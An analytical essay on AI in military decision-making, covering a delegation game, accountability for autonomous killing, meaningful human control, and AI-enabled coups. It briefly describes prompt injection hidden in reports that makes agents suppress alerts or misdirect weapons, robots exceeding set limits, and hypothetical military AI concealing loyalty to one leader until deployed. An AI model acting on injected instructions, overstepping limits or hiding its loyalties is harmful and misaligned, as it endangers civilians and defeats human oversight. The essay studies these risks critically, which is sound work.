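If machines come to make better decisions than officers, an army would have a reason to use them even against a slow enemy. That reason might even be humane, since Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people could make more compassionate choices than a hurried officer. Competition is needed to explain why armies would rely on machines that are faster but no better, when both sides would prefer that neither did.

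### The delegation game

Hill and Gerras appeal to "simple game theory" without writing the game down. In a version with invented numbers, two rivals, Blue and Red, each choose whether to keep human approval for strikes or delegate the decision to machines. Higher numbers are better, and Blue's number comes first.

| | Red keeps approval | Red delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
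| **Blue delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Red keeps human approval, Blue gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by delegating. If Red delegates, Blue gets 1 by keeping approval and 2 by delegating. So Blue does better by delegating whatever Red does, and the same is true of Red. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides delegate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept human approval. Neither can get back to 3 alone, because the side that restores approval first drops to 1.

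These numbers leave out the harm machines do by mistake, such as hitting their own troops or starting a fight nobody wanted. Suppose such errors lower the payoff by 2 for whoever delegates.

| | Red keeps approval | Red delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Blue delegates** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Red keeps human approval, Blue now gets 3 by keeping it too and 2 by delegating. If Red delegates, Blue gets 1 by keeping approval and 0 by delegating. Keeping approval is the best choice whatever the other side does, so the race never starts. In the first table, speed made delegating better by 1 point in either case, so the result reverses if errors take away more than 1 point. The argument that competition removes people therefore depends on how decisive speed is and how much harm the errors do.

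Two changes to the game make the race more likely again. First, being slow against a fast enemy may be catastrophic. If a side that keeps human approval while the other delegates gets −1 instead of 1, and errors still subtract 2, Blue should keep approval if Red does (3 against 2) but delegate if Red delegates (0 against −1). Either both sides keep people or both remove them, depending on what each expects the other to do.

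The second change concerns who suffers from the errors. A confused swarm may sink the other side's ferry rather than its owner's ship. In this version, the slow side's payoff before errors is the original 1, and each delegating side's errors reduce its own payoff by only 0.5 and its rival's by 1.5. The total loss is still 2, but delegating is again the better choice, because it yields 3.5 rather than 3 if the rival keeps approval, and 0 rather than −0.5 if the rival delegates. Both sides delegate and end up with 0, because a loss that would have deterred them if they had borne it themselves doesn't deter them when most of it falls on the enemy.

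### What each side expects of the other

American writers tend to assume that China will delegate military decisions to AI. Hill and Gerras give three reasons why Russia and China would want to: their working-age populations are shrinking, authoritarian rulers fear coups by their own officers, and both states fear American power. Machines would help with the first two problems because they don't have to be recruited and don't plot coups.

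The evidence on China is more mixed. Kania found that PLA commanders distrust subordinates and like to bypass them, sometimes directing small units from far up the chain of command. That distrust could make machines attractive as a substitute for unreliable people, but it could equally make commanders reluctant to hand decisions to machines. The Communist Party also worries about control, and Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party. In CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, most of the Chinese writers surveyed expected people to stay in command, especially of strategy, though a minority argued otherwise. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes Chinese command by AI as a distant prospect.

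Chinese officers study American programmes closely and fear falling a generation behind. Each side can find reasons for alarm in the other's plans, and its response gives the other side more. This is dangerous in the version of the game where both sides would keep human approval if they trusted each other to do so. Observers also can't easily check whether a side has kept it. Scharre notes that analysts can count aircraft and tanks but can't readily compare algorithms, and a drone's hardware often doesn't reveal whether it waits for approval, as with the Altius.

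Leaders also act on the harm they expect from errors, which may differ from the actual harm. In the AI strategy memo of the Department of War (2026), as the US defense department now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what people intend. If both sides in the game thought that errors would reduce their payoff by 0.5 when they really reduce it by 2, both would delegate and get 0.

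Most of the memo is about adopting AI quickly, for instance by fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The public text doesn't tell commanders to remove people from strikes. But rushed adoption leaves less time to find faults, which makes it riskier to delegate decisions to AI later. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the plan rewards fast adoption rather than reliability. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though he called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables".

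### From approving strikes to setting aims

These writers expect people to move from approving each action to supervising, and then to setting aims before the fighting starts. Few of them expect a government to remove people by decree.

Hill and Gerras (2024) explain the first step in this argument in an essay named after an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. In the episode, Lucy and a friend wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt, and when it speeds up they hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster. A targeting officer may face the same problem. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and the officer needs three minutes for each, 160 will be waiting after four hours. The officer can approve targets in batches, accept whatever the software recommends, or change its settings so that fewer decisions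 arrive. All three clear the queue and leave a person formally in the loop, but the software makes more of the choices.

Three officers assigned from the start could have kept up with all 60 targets an hour, and no queue would have formed. Hill and Gerras reply that in an intense battle everyone needs help at once. Even so, the essay treats two problems as one. More staff can handle a large volume of decisions if the army will pay for them, but no number of officers can approve a shot that the ship must fire within two seconds. The argument for removing people is much stronger when time is that short.

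Next, people stop approving each action and only supervise. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) presents this as inevitable for more and more systems, and quotes the US Army secretary's remark that a human brain cannot keep up with 1,000 incoming drones. Jamming is another cause, because a drone whose radio link is cut has to act alone or give up, even when a human would have time to decide.

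Human supervision may mean little in practice if intervening is almost never worthwhile. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He added that people could watch the AI but that anyone who tried to intervene would lose too.

Humans would still set the aims. Scharre borrows chess champion Garry Kasparov's "shepherd model", in which machines are the experts and people oversee them. In Lacey's version, staff officers and AI would spell out the commander's intent before the war in a statement tens of thousands of pages long, tested in thousands of simulations. Once war began, the machines would follow it to the end, which is why he calls it "humanity's last order". Officers would need to understand war better than ever, because they could not learn from the first battle in time to affect it. They would also have to write every moral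 limit into the order, since the machines would supply none of their own.

This gives people a large but odd role. Lacey admits that such systems may collapse when they meet something outside their training, just when someone would need to revise the order. Johnson's worry about machines that keep pursuing an outdated goal would then apply to a whole war plan.

### How much speed decides

Speed is decisive when a missile is seconds from a ship. Scharre expects cyberwarfare to speed up soonest, because attacks on computer networks don't depend on moving ships and fuel. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* limits its argument to "a specific class of decisions" in which attackers move much faster than defenders, and would keep people in most planning and intelligence work.

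The broader forecasts are right only if speed decides whole wars. Scale AI compares fast decisions to a game of chess in which one player makes three moves for each of the opponent's. The faster player would win, because a chess move takes effect at once and uses up no supplies. In war, an order to a fleet may take days to carry out, and a commander who chooses targets three times as fast with the same stock of missiles may run out sooner. Lacey himself expects that if the loser of the first battles refuses to give up, both sides will exhaust their drones and missiles, and the war will return to soldiers on the ground.

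Recent wars give these forecasts little support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran but had not brought strategic success. Scharre observes that drones have helped freeze the front in Ukraine because neither side can gather troops for an assault without being seen.

Defenders of the view can fairly answer that neither war was fought between two forces that had both delegated decisions to AI. Iran had no comparable system with which to exploit American delays. A war between the United States and China might be different, and no war so far can settle the question. The claim of overwhelming first-mover advantage therefore rests on scenarios, several of them written by people who sell the systems. They may be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to check their estimate of how much speed is worth, since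 the result of the game depends on it.

### How costly the errors are

Scharre compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and drive prices down before anyone can step in. In a "flash war", one side's drones might respond to a movement by the other's, and each response might trigger another until the two sides were in a battle that neither government had chosen. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, but two countries at war have no equivalent body above them to halt the fighting.

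Errors can also lose battles. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that they can cascade, leading a system to mark civilians as targets while it misses real threats. The rival in the game would gain from some of these mistakes and could try to cause more. Scale AI lists several ways to cause them, including decoys and instructions hidden in reports that an AI agent reads. Language models don't reliably distinguish information from commands, so a planted sentence could make an agent suppress an alert or misdirect a weapon.

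One of the company's own examples shows how uneven the risk can be. In 2020 a Pentagon office tested computer vision for spotting intruders at military sites. The models matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness, but were of little use at dawn and dusk. The office advised cutting the guard force by half in good conditions and using all of it at dawn and dusk and in bad weather. Human guards made the system safe because the office had found its weak hours in testing, but in war the enemy may find them first and attack at dusk.

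This example also suggests that armies need not make a single choice between keeping people and delegating to machines. Scale AI, though it promotes agentic warfare, would give machines wide freedom where time is short, the task is tightly bounded or the effects are largely reversible. It would probably require direct human decisions for targeting individuals, fighting in cities and actions that might escalate a war, even if that slowed operations. In the game's terms, an army could delegate where the benefit of speed outweighs the harm from errors, and keep people elsewhere. This forecast is more convincing than one in which people disappear generally, and Jensen and colleagues likewise deny that planning at machine speed has to put people off the loop.

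### Whether the outcome is inevitable

*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, calls the vision of agentic warfare "techno-determinist", meaning that it treats the course of technology as fixed and human choices as irrelevant. The paper criticises a prediction by Alexandr Wang, a founder of Scale AI, that AI agents will take an army from first strike to victory before a weaker enemy understands what is happening. The organisation argues that agentic warfare is a choice, which law and policy can shape. Engineers could make the human role a central design requirement and build systems that people can inspect and interrupt.

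Hill and Gerras would answer that rivalry drives the change. Each government does choose, but in fear of what the other will do, and moral objections have a "dismal record" of preventing terrible weapons. They still want arms control, and think it works better once both sides have the weapon and the United States can negotiate from strength.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks one country's restraint can settle the matter, but it doesn't justify the word "inevitable", which Hill and Gerras also use. Whether the same two players delegate decisions or keep people in them depends on a few numbers, some of which governments can change. Testing shows leaders how much damage errors do, and inspections could reduce each side's fear that the other has already delegated. Building the weapons first to bargain later may increase that fear, and the other side could delegate before talks begin.

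The start of a war may be where it is hardest to separate human decisions from automated ones. Lacey wants people to decide whether to begin a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. He also wants military systems to defend themselves without waiting for a president's permission, and he counts massive cyberattacks on the enemy within seconds as defence. If one side's system mistook an exercise for an attack and responded this way, the other side's system would respond to a real attack, and war would begin without either president having decided to start it.

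## The view that killing must remain a human decision

Some people would object to such a war even if neither system had made a mistake. They hold that people should make the decision to kill, even if machines were faster than any officer and made fewer errors. They are concerned with what people owe to those they kill and to the families and civilians nearby. The philosophers, lawyers and humanitarian organisations who defend this view don't all ask for the same thing, so a safeguard that satisfies some may not satisfy others.

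### Who answers for the dead

In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would tie up too many troops. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

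The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander is a more natural person to blame, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people take seriously. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

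A responsibility gap arises when a machine is independent enough to relieve people of blame but can't take the blame itself. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons wrongs either the victims, for whose deaths nobody answers, or an officer who is punished for something she couldn't control. He thinks respect for an enemy at least requires someone to accept responsibility for killing him, and that without this, armies treat their enemies like vermin. He objects to anti-personnel mines on similar grounds, because nobody decides who will step on them.

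Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who can act independently but don't fully understand what they are doing. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) uses the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them kill, and nobody doubts that Kony and the other adults who armed them are responsible. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligence. By the same reasoning, the commander in Sparrow's own example is to blame for sending out a machine that might massacre prisoners for convenience.

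The reply works less well for rare failures of a properly tested weapon. Simpson and Müller compare such a weapon to a bridge built for vehicles of up to 5 tons. If the bridge collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is at fault. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are at fault. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller accept that weapons may also cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, provided that the risks fall fairly on the people exposed to them. The comparison fits war less well because an enemy, unlike a flood, looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails, so nobody can be confident that failures will be rare.

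Lawyers disagree about whether the responsibility gap exists. A Verfassungsblog post (2024) flatly denies it, using Israel's Lavender system to show how courts could still assign responsibility. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, think existing law struggles when software leads people into a targeting error, because programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders may all have contributed. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would divide responsibility along the chain of command. But criminal law usually requires knowledge and intention, and each person may have too little of these for a conviction.

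Sparrow also wants more than someone to blame. He thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided on a death and why. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes accountability, which makes someone an appropriate person to blame, from answerability, which means being able to explain what was done. A commander may deserve blame for sending out a machine and still be unable to tell a family why it picked their son. Simpson and Müller have a good answer about blame, but it doesn't give the family that explanation.

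### What a person is owed before being killed

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned the Human Rights Council in 2013 that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). He thought that taking any human life requires at least some deliberation, and that machines should not have this power because they lack "morality and mortality" (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). A soldier knows what it is to face death and can decide to spare someone. Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force.

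The philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that there is a moral and legal duty not to give machines the authority to kill without human supervision. This argument doesn't depend on how often the machines are wrong, because even a correctly identified enemy soldier would die without anyone having considered whether to kill him.

Many soldiers already die without anyone considering them individually, as when a gunner fires at a grid square 20 kilometres away. Sparrow turned to an argument from respect in *Robots and respect* (2016). A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Sharkey (2018) opposes autonomous weapons, but she finds that other weapons also offend against dignity and that the concept of dignity is ambiguous. She advises opponents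 to draw on several objections, whereas *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* would put dignity first.

Sharkey's advice seems sound, but the dignity argument is persuasive where a weapon singles out individuals. A machine that sinks a warship kills its crew because they are aboard, whereas one that searches a town for men whose movements and contacts match a profile makes a finding about each man without anyone hearing his side. Supporters of the argument should also accept that if dignity requires reflection, human approval alone isn't enough, because an officer who approves a name after a glance hasn't deliberated either.

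### Weighing civilians against military advantage

The law of war's rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, holds that a person must make this judgement. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Asaro finds the same requirement implicit in the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on military necessity.

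Suppose an air force wants to destroy a bridge, and three people live in a house beside it. On Monday the bridge carries the enemy's only supply road, and a commander might lawfully decide to attack. On Tuesday the enemy opens a second road. The expected harm to the family is the same, but the military advantage is smaller, and the attack may now be unlawful. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for cutting a supply road. Heyns's 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council points out that lawyers interpret the proportionality rule through ideas such as good faith, common sense and what a reasonable commander would do.

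Some conclude from this that machines can't make such evaluations. That may change, and Heyns's report says only that it "remains to be seen" how far programmers can translate these ideas into software. Others conclude that the law places the duty on people, whatever machines can do. Better software doesn't refute this, but the duty may not require a human decision at the moment of attack. A commander could make the evaluation beforehand and let a weapon act on it. The evaluation would then be valid only until the facts changed, which might take a week in an empty sea and a few minutes in a city.

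### The case that machines would be more humane

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, which machines don't feel. He proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, a component that would check intended attacks against those laws and block any that would violate them.

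Heyns's report considers this case fairly. A soldier who sees an unknown figure in a doorway may shoot to save himself, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. Robots don't rape, and they can keep a record of what they did. The report even considers whether armies might have a duty to use machines if they complied better with the law, just as some human rights groups say that armies with guided bombs should use them instead of less accurate ones.

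If human crews killed ten civilians in every hundred strikes and machines killed four, insisting on human crews would mean six more civilian deaths per hundred strikes. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the victims' families by appealing to human dignity. CNA (2018) similarly argues that treaty talks should concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on the process of human control.

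A machine's lack of feeling also has drawbacks. Pity and disgust have led soldiers to refuse orders to commit massacres, but a machine will carry out such an order unless its makers have prevented it. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz compare autonomous weapons with earlier forms of systematic killing and argue that the weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, and that authorisation and routine make this worse.

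Much of the conflict disappears if software may stop a shot but not fire one. In the example, officers would decide on every strike and the software would block those in which it detected civilians. Deaths might fall to four or fewer, because civilians would die only if both the officer and the software missed them. If there is a duty to use better machines, armies could often meet it this way. Some soldiers would die because the software wrongly blocked a shot. The arrangement also doesn't work where an officer has no time to decide, though in the clearest such cases the target is an incoming missile with nobody aboard.

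Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, comes close to this position in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He describes a mistake he made during a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in on his platoon. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wouldn't let it make the decision.

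Ramos argues that killing must remain a human decision because "AI computes; it does not judge". A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground.

The story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, because the human judgment in it was wrong. It is much better evidence for what Sparrow wants to protect. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could explain what he had known and why he had acted, and he is still explaining it 17 years later.

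### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed a standard of meaningful human control, under which people must have enough information, time and authority over an attack to be responsible for it. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* describes how the international campaign against killer robots moved from demanding a ban to demanding this standard. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase, partly because they could interpret it in different ways. Asaro thinks it requires a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others think a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures has enough control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself.

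*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes a definition of "meaningful human control". It starts from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. For example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help an injured stranger and still be unable to do it, so their behaviour doesn't respond to reasons in the way that responsibility requires.

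The first condition they derive for machines is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them, and hold fire if the commander's reasons required it. Good test results don't prove that a system does this. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without fail, but it was relying on the snow behind the wolves and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

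The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, there is a responsibility gap even if everyone acted in good faith.

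Control in this sense doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both conditions, and meeting them is part of the reason she is guilty.

### One strike that passes and one that fails

A commander wants to destroy an air-defence radar in an empty desert. She sends a drone to spend 30 minutes searching a marked area for that type of radar. She has trained with the drone and knows it can't distinguish an enemy radar from an allied one of the same type, so she first confirms that no allies are there. Realistic tests have shown that the drone breaks off an attack when it detects people or vehicles arriving near the target. When a shepherd's truck stops beside the radar, the drone turns away, then attacks after the truck has gone.

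The drone meets the standard. It responded to a fact that mattered to the commander, and it would not have attacked while the truck was there. The attack can be traced to her because she understood the weapon and accepted responsibility for using it, even though nobody approved the attack when it happened.

In the second strike, software rates the people in a town by their suspected links to an armed group, as Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes Lavender doing in Gaza. In this invented case, the software relies on phone records. A fighter has sold his phone to a baker, and the software now gives the baker the fighter's rating. Its engineers know phones change hands but assume officers check who has them. The officer assumes the software has already checked, spends 20 seconds on the file and approves a strike on the baker's house.

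This strike fails both conditions, although a human approved it. The software relied on the phone, just as the other program relied on the snow. Nobody both understood this weakness and felt responsible for it. Sylvia (2025) lists low human involvement and a high tolerance for error among the concerns about Israel's actual systems.

Asaro would reject the desert strike too, because no person decided at the time to kill the radar's crew. So Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory closes much of Sparrow's gap, but it doesn't require anyone to consider the people at the target as individuals, as the dignity argument does.

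Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons may not point to a single action. Suppose the shepherd's truck stays and the radar is about to guide a missile towards an aircraft with two crew. Reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack, and even a drone that responded perfectly to every reason would still have to either attack or turn away. If the commander has told it to turn away in doubtful cases, the choice is hers, but it is hard to call the choice anyone's if it comes from some weighting in the software that she has never seen.

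### From control to command

Some military researchers think the standard requires the wrong kind of human role. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that close supervision slows the force and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", modelled on how many Western armies treat junior officers. A commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. In their model, the subordinate may be a machine, which may delegate parts of the task to other machines. Deveraux (2026) makes a related proposal that US policy define human judgment across the whole engagement process instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

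Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance that doesn't get through, so it takes the detour to save the soldier's life. The commander approves when the request arrives later. The researchers regard this as the disciplined initiative that armies want from a good subordinate.

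Now suppose the mission is a strike, and the 5 per cent is the highest acceptable chance of killing a civilian. The drone estimates the chance at 7 per cent, can't reach the commander, and attacks because the purpose of the mission was to destroy the target. The commander can approve a detour afterwards, but she can't undo a death. Initiative that is welcome in an ambulance would here impose a risk on civilians that no person had agreed to.

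The comparison with junior officers also fails on responsibility. A lieutenant who exceeds his orders can be court-martialled, which is part of why his commander can safely give him so much freedom. Because a machine can't be court-martialled, responsibility has to pass back up to someone who wasn't in control, as in Sparrow's dilemma. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always lies behind a deployment, and they place accountability at the level of the military unit. That may help a court establish what went wrong, but it helps less when a family wants to know who decided, because it identifies a unit rather than a person.

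Human command could keep much of what this view protects if the limits were absolute. The drone would have to abandon the strike at 7 per cent, however important the target, and the order would have to expire before the commander's evaluation went out of date. One named person would have to understand the system and answer for it. The desert strike roughly meets these conditions, but they are harder to meet when one order governs hundreds of machines that pass tasks to one another. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that meaningful control must extend to speed and scale, and that systems must stay within their users' cognitive capacity.

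Even the strictest version fails to meet Heyns and Asaro's demand, because the commander decides what kinds of target her machines may attack and at what risk to others, but never considers the particular people who die. This may be no worse than artillery when the target is a radar in the desert, but when the targets are people on a list, it would remove the only point at which someone might have looked at a file and decided to let a person live.

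## The view that humans will keep only the costs of war

The most pessimistic forecast is that people will no longer make decisions or fight in wars, but will still be killed, displaced, taxed and ruled by whoever wins. Those who predict this don't want it to happen. Some think machines will surpass the people who use them, while others think rulers will no longer need soldiers and will treat the public worse as a result.

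### From in the loop to under it

*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) suggests that this may be the last century in which people are the main decision-makers and fighters in war. Future battlefields might exclude both commanders and operators, although "the targets of such a war may still include human populations and nations". The title comes from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to a future AI like the slow calls of whales.

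Zweibelson describes people moving from in the loop to on it, and then behind it, where the AI acts too fast for them to follow and they can only react to what it has done. Finally they are under the loop, and something other than humans makes every important decision for human civilisation, including those about defence.

That something might be a superintelligent AI, or people whom genetic engineering or brain implants have changed so much that ordinary humans can't understand them. Ordinary people would then live as wards or slaves. Zweibelson borrows the term "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a single authority over the whole world.

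He also asks whether people understand what the machines are doing and whether they go along with it. At first officers do both, because working with AI wins battles. As the systems improve, officers still go along with them but no longer understand them. This is the most plausible part of the forecast, since it only requires an army to stay satisfied with results it can no longer check, and doesn't require machines to rebel.

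Zweibelson assumes that AI able to match people at every task is decades away, if it is possible at all, and that existing AI can't go beyond the limits of its code. Drawing on a survey of expert opinion that Bostrom reported, he roughly estimates that people would lose their understanding between 2040 and 2080 and that superintelligence might arrive between 2075 and 2100. These assumptions have not held up well. Language models now do many tasks that nobody programmed them to do, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, notes that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. If they are right, armies have much less time to prepare than Zweibelson thought.

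The final stage is also an odd forecast about war, because a singleton might oppress or kill people but would have no rival state to fight. People are more likely to be left with only the costs of war in the stage before, when several states still fight each other with systems that their officers can't follow. Zweibelson says little about why those states would let their own populations suffer, which may depend more on politics than on superintelligence.

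### Rulers who don't need soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they depend on them for work, taxes and military service. A king who wants 200,000 men to fight has to offer them something, or at least avoid giving them a reason to desert. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and if he does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they might overthrow him or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A ruler with an army of machines would not need to bargain with soldiers or risk their refusal.

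Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue. A government with oil doesn't have to tax its citizens much, so it has less reason to listen to them. It can also use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state with an automated economy and an automated army might not even have to buy the army's loyalty. Low taxes would do little to compensate citizens for losing a means of putting pressure on their government.

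Humans could be left with only the costs of war without anyone planning it. Each AI system may do exactly what its users ask, while governments adopt more systems because they fear falling behind, as in the delegation game.

A coup could remove the same checks much faster. Suppose a president needs ten battalion commanders to help him seize power illegally, and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11 per cent. If machines under one command replace the ten battalions, he needs only one order. (Real officers watch one another, so both obedience and refusal can spread, and the human check is less predictable than the sum suggests.)

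Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so the danger could arise before an army is fully automated. In one of its scenarios, a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and some of the robots obey illegal orders. In another, the head of an AI project gives the machines a loyalty to himself that they conceal until they are in service.

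Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, buying it from several suppliers, and making sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Such training would restore something like the soldier's refusal. But armies are attracted to machines partly because they obey, so commanders may not want one that decides for itself whether an order is legal. Today's military systems leave that question to their operators.

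Soldiers' freedom to stop fighting can also shorten a war. Zweibelson recalls that the Taliban spent years calling, texting and visiting members of the Afghan security forces to weaken their will to resist. In 2021 those forces collapsed faster than their Western advisers had expected. Whether or not this was good for Afghanistan, the Taliban couldn't have used family ties or fear to persuade robots to stop fighting.

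### Did mass armies widen political rights?

If rulers made concessions because they needed soldiers, political rights should have grown with mass armies. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) theorize that conscripts fight well only if they have a reason to, so governments that depend on them have to give them a stake in the result. Historians have long suspected that the need to fund near-constant wars similarly led early modern kings to share power. But according to an article on Naked Capitalism (2025), it has been hard to show whether war was the cause.

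*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) provides the best test of the claim about conscripts. It uses records from the early nineteenth century onward, covering 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) in which some men still lacked the vote. Governments extended the vote to more men in 47 of those country-years. The paper estimates the chance of an extension in a given year, controlling for wealth, urbanisation and other factors.

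| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| **Without conscription** | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| **With conscription** | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Conscription by itself made little difference, but a country that sent conscripts to war was several times as likely to give more men the vote. There was no such effect on votes for women, whom almost no state conscripted, which makes it less likely that a general wartime mood explains the result. Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917 is an example of the bargain. The government needed conscripts for an unpopular draft and gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21.

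The rest of the study gives the theory less support. Conscription did not make a transition to democracy more likely, even just after a war, when rulers had most reason to fear returning soldiers. It also did not protect democracies from coups. Conscripts helped carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, although French conscripts saved Charles de Gaulle's government by refusing to obey rebel officers. Ingesson and colleagues think the attitudes of professional officers matter more than how an army recruits its soldiers. This doesn't refute Forethought, which worries that machines could replace the officers too, but it means that ordinary soldiers have been an unreliable check.

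The exact percentages are uncertain because the study covers only 47 extensions. It also shows how men gained the vote, not how they might lose it. Americans kept their political rights after the United States ended its draft in 1973. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the government still needed those citizens as workers, taxpayers and volunteers. Their argument is strongest if people lose all of these roles at about the same time, which has no historical precedent.

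*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such forecasts, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because people who notice they are losing influence may use what they have left to slow the process, particularly while they can still vote and strike.

### Whether leaders fight more when their own side is safe

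In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that ordinary people oppose war because they bear its costs. If he was right, a government that sends machines instead of soldiers has less opposition to fear. Opinion polls and the actions of governments give conflicting evidence on this.

Surveys support Kant. *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024) reports that people in democracies are consistently less willing to support a war when they know conscripts will fight it. But Margulies's own study of 177 states between 1816 and 2011 found no sign that conscription made governments less likely to start conflicts. If anything, states with conscription started more of them.

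One possible explanation is that a draft threatens fewer people than it seems to. Denmark conscripts only 6.5 per cent of the men in each age group. More than 57 per cent of the American men eligible for the draft during the Vietnam War legally avoided service, which was easiest for those with political influence. Margulies therefore looked at how much of the population was in the armed forces, and found that armies were rarely large enough to make a difference. Dangerous surroundings may also lead a state both to conscript and to fight, which could hide some of the draft's restraining effect, though he controlled for this as well as he could.

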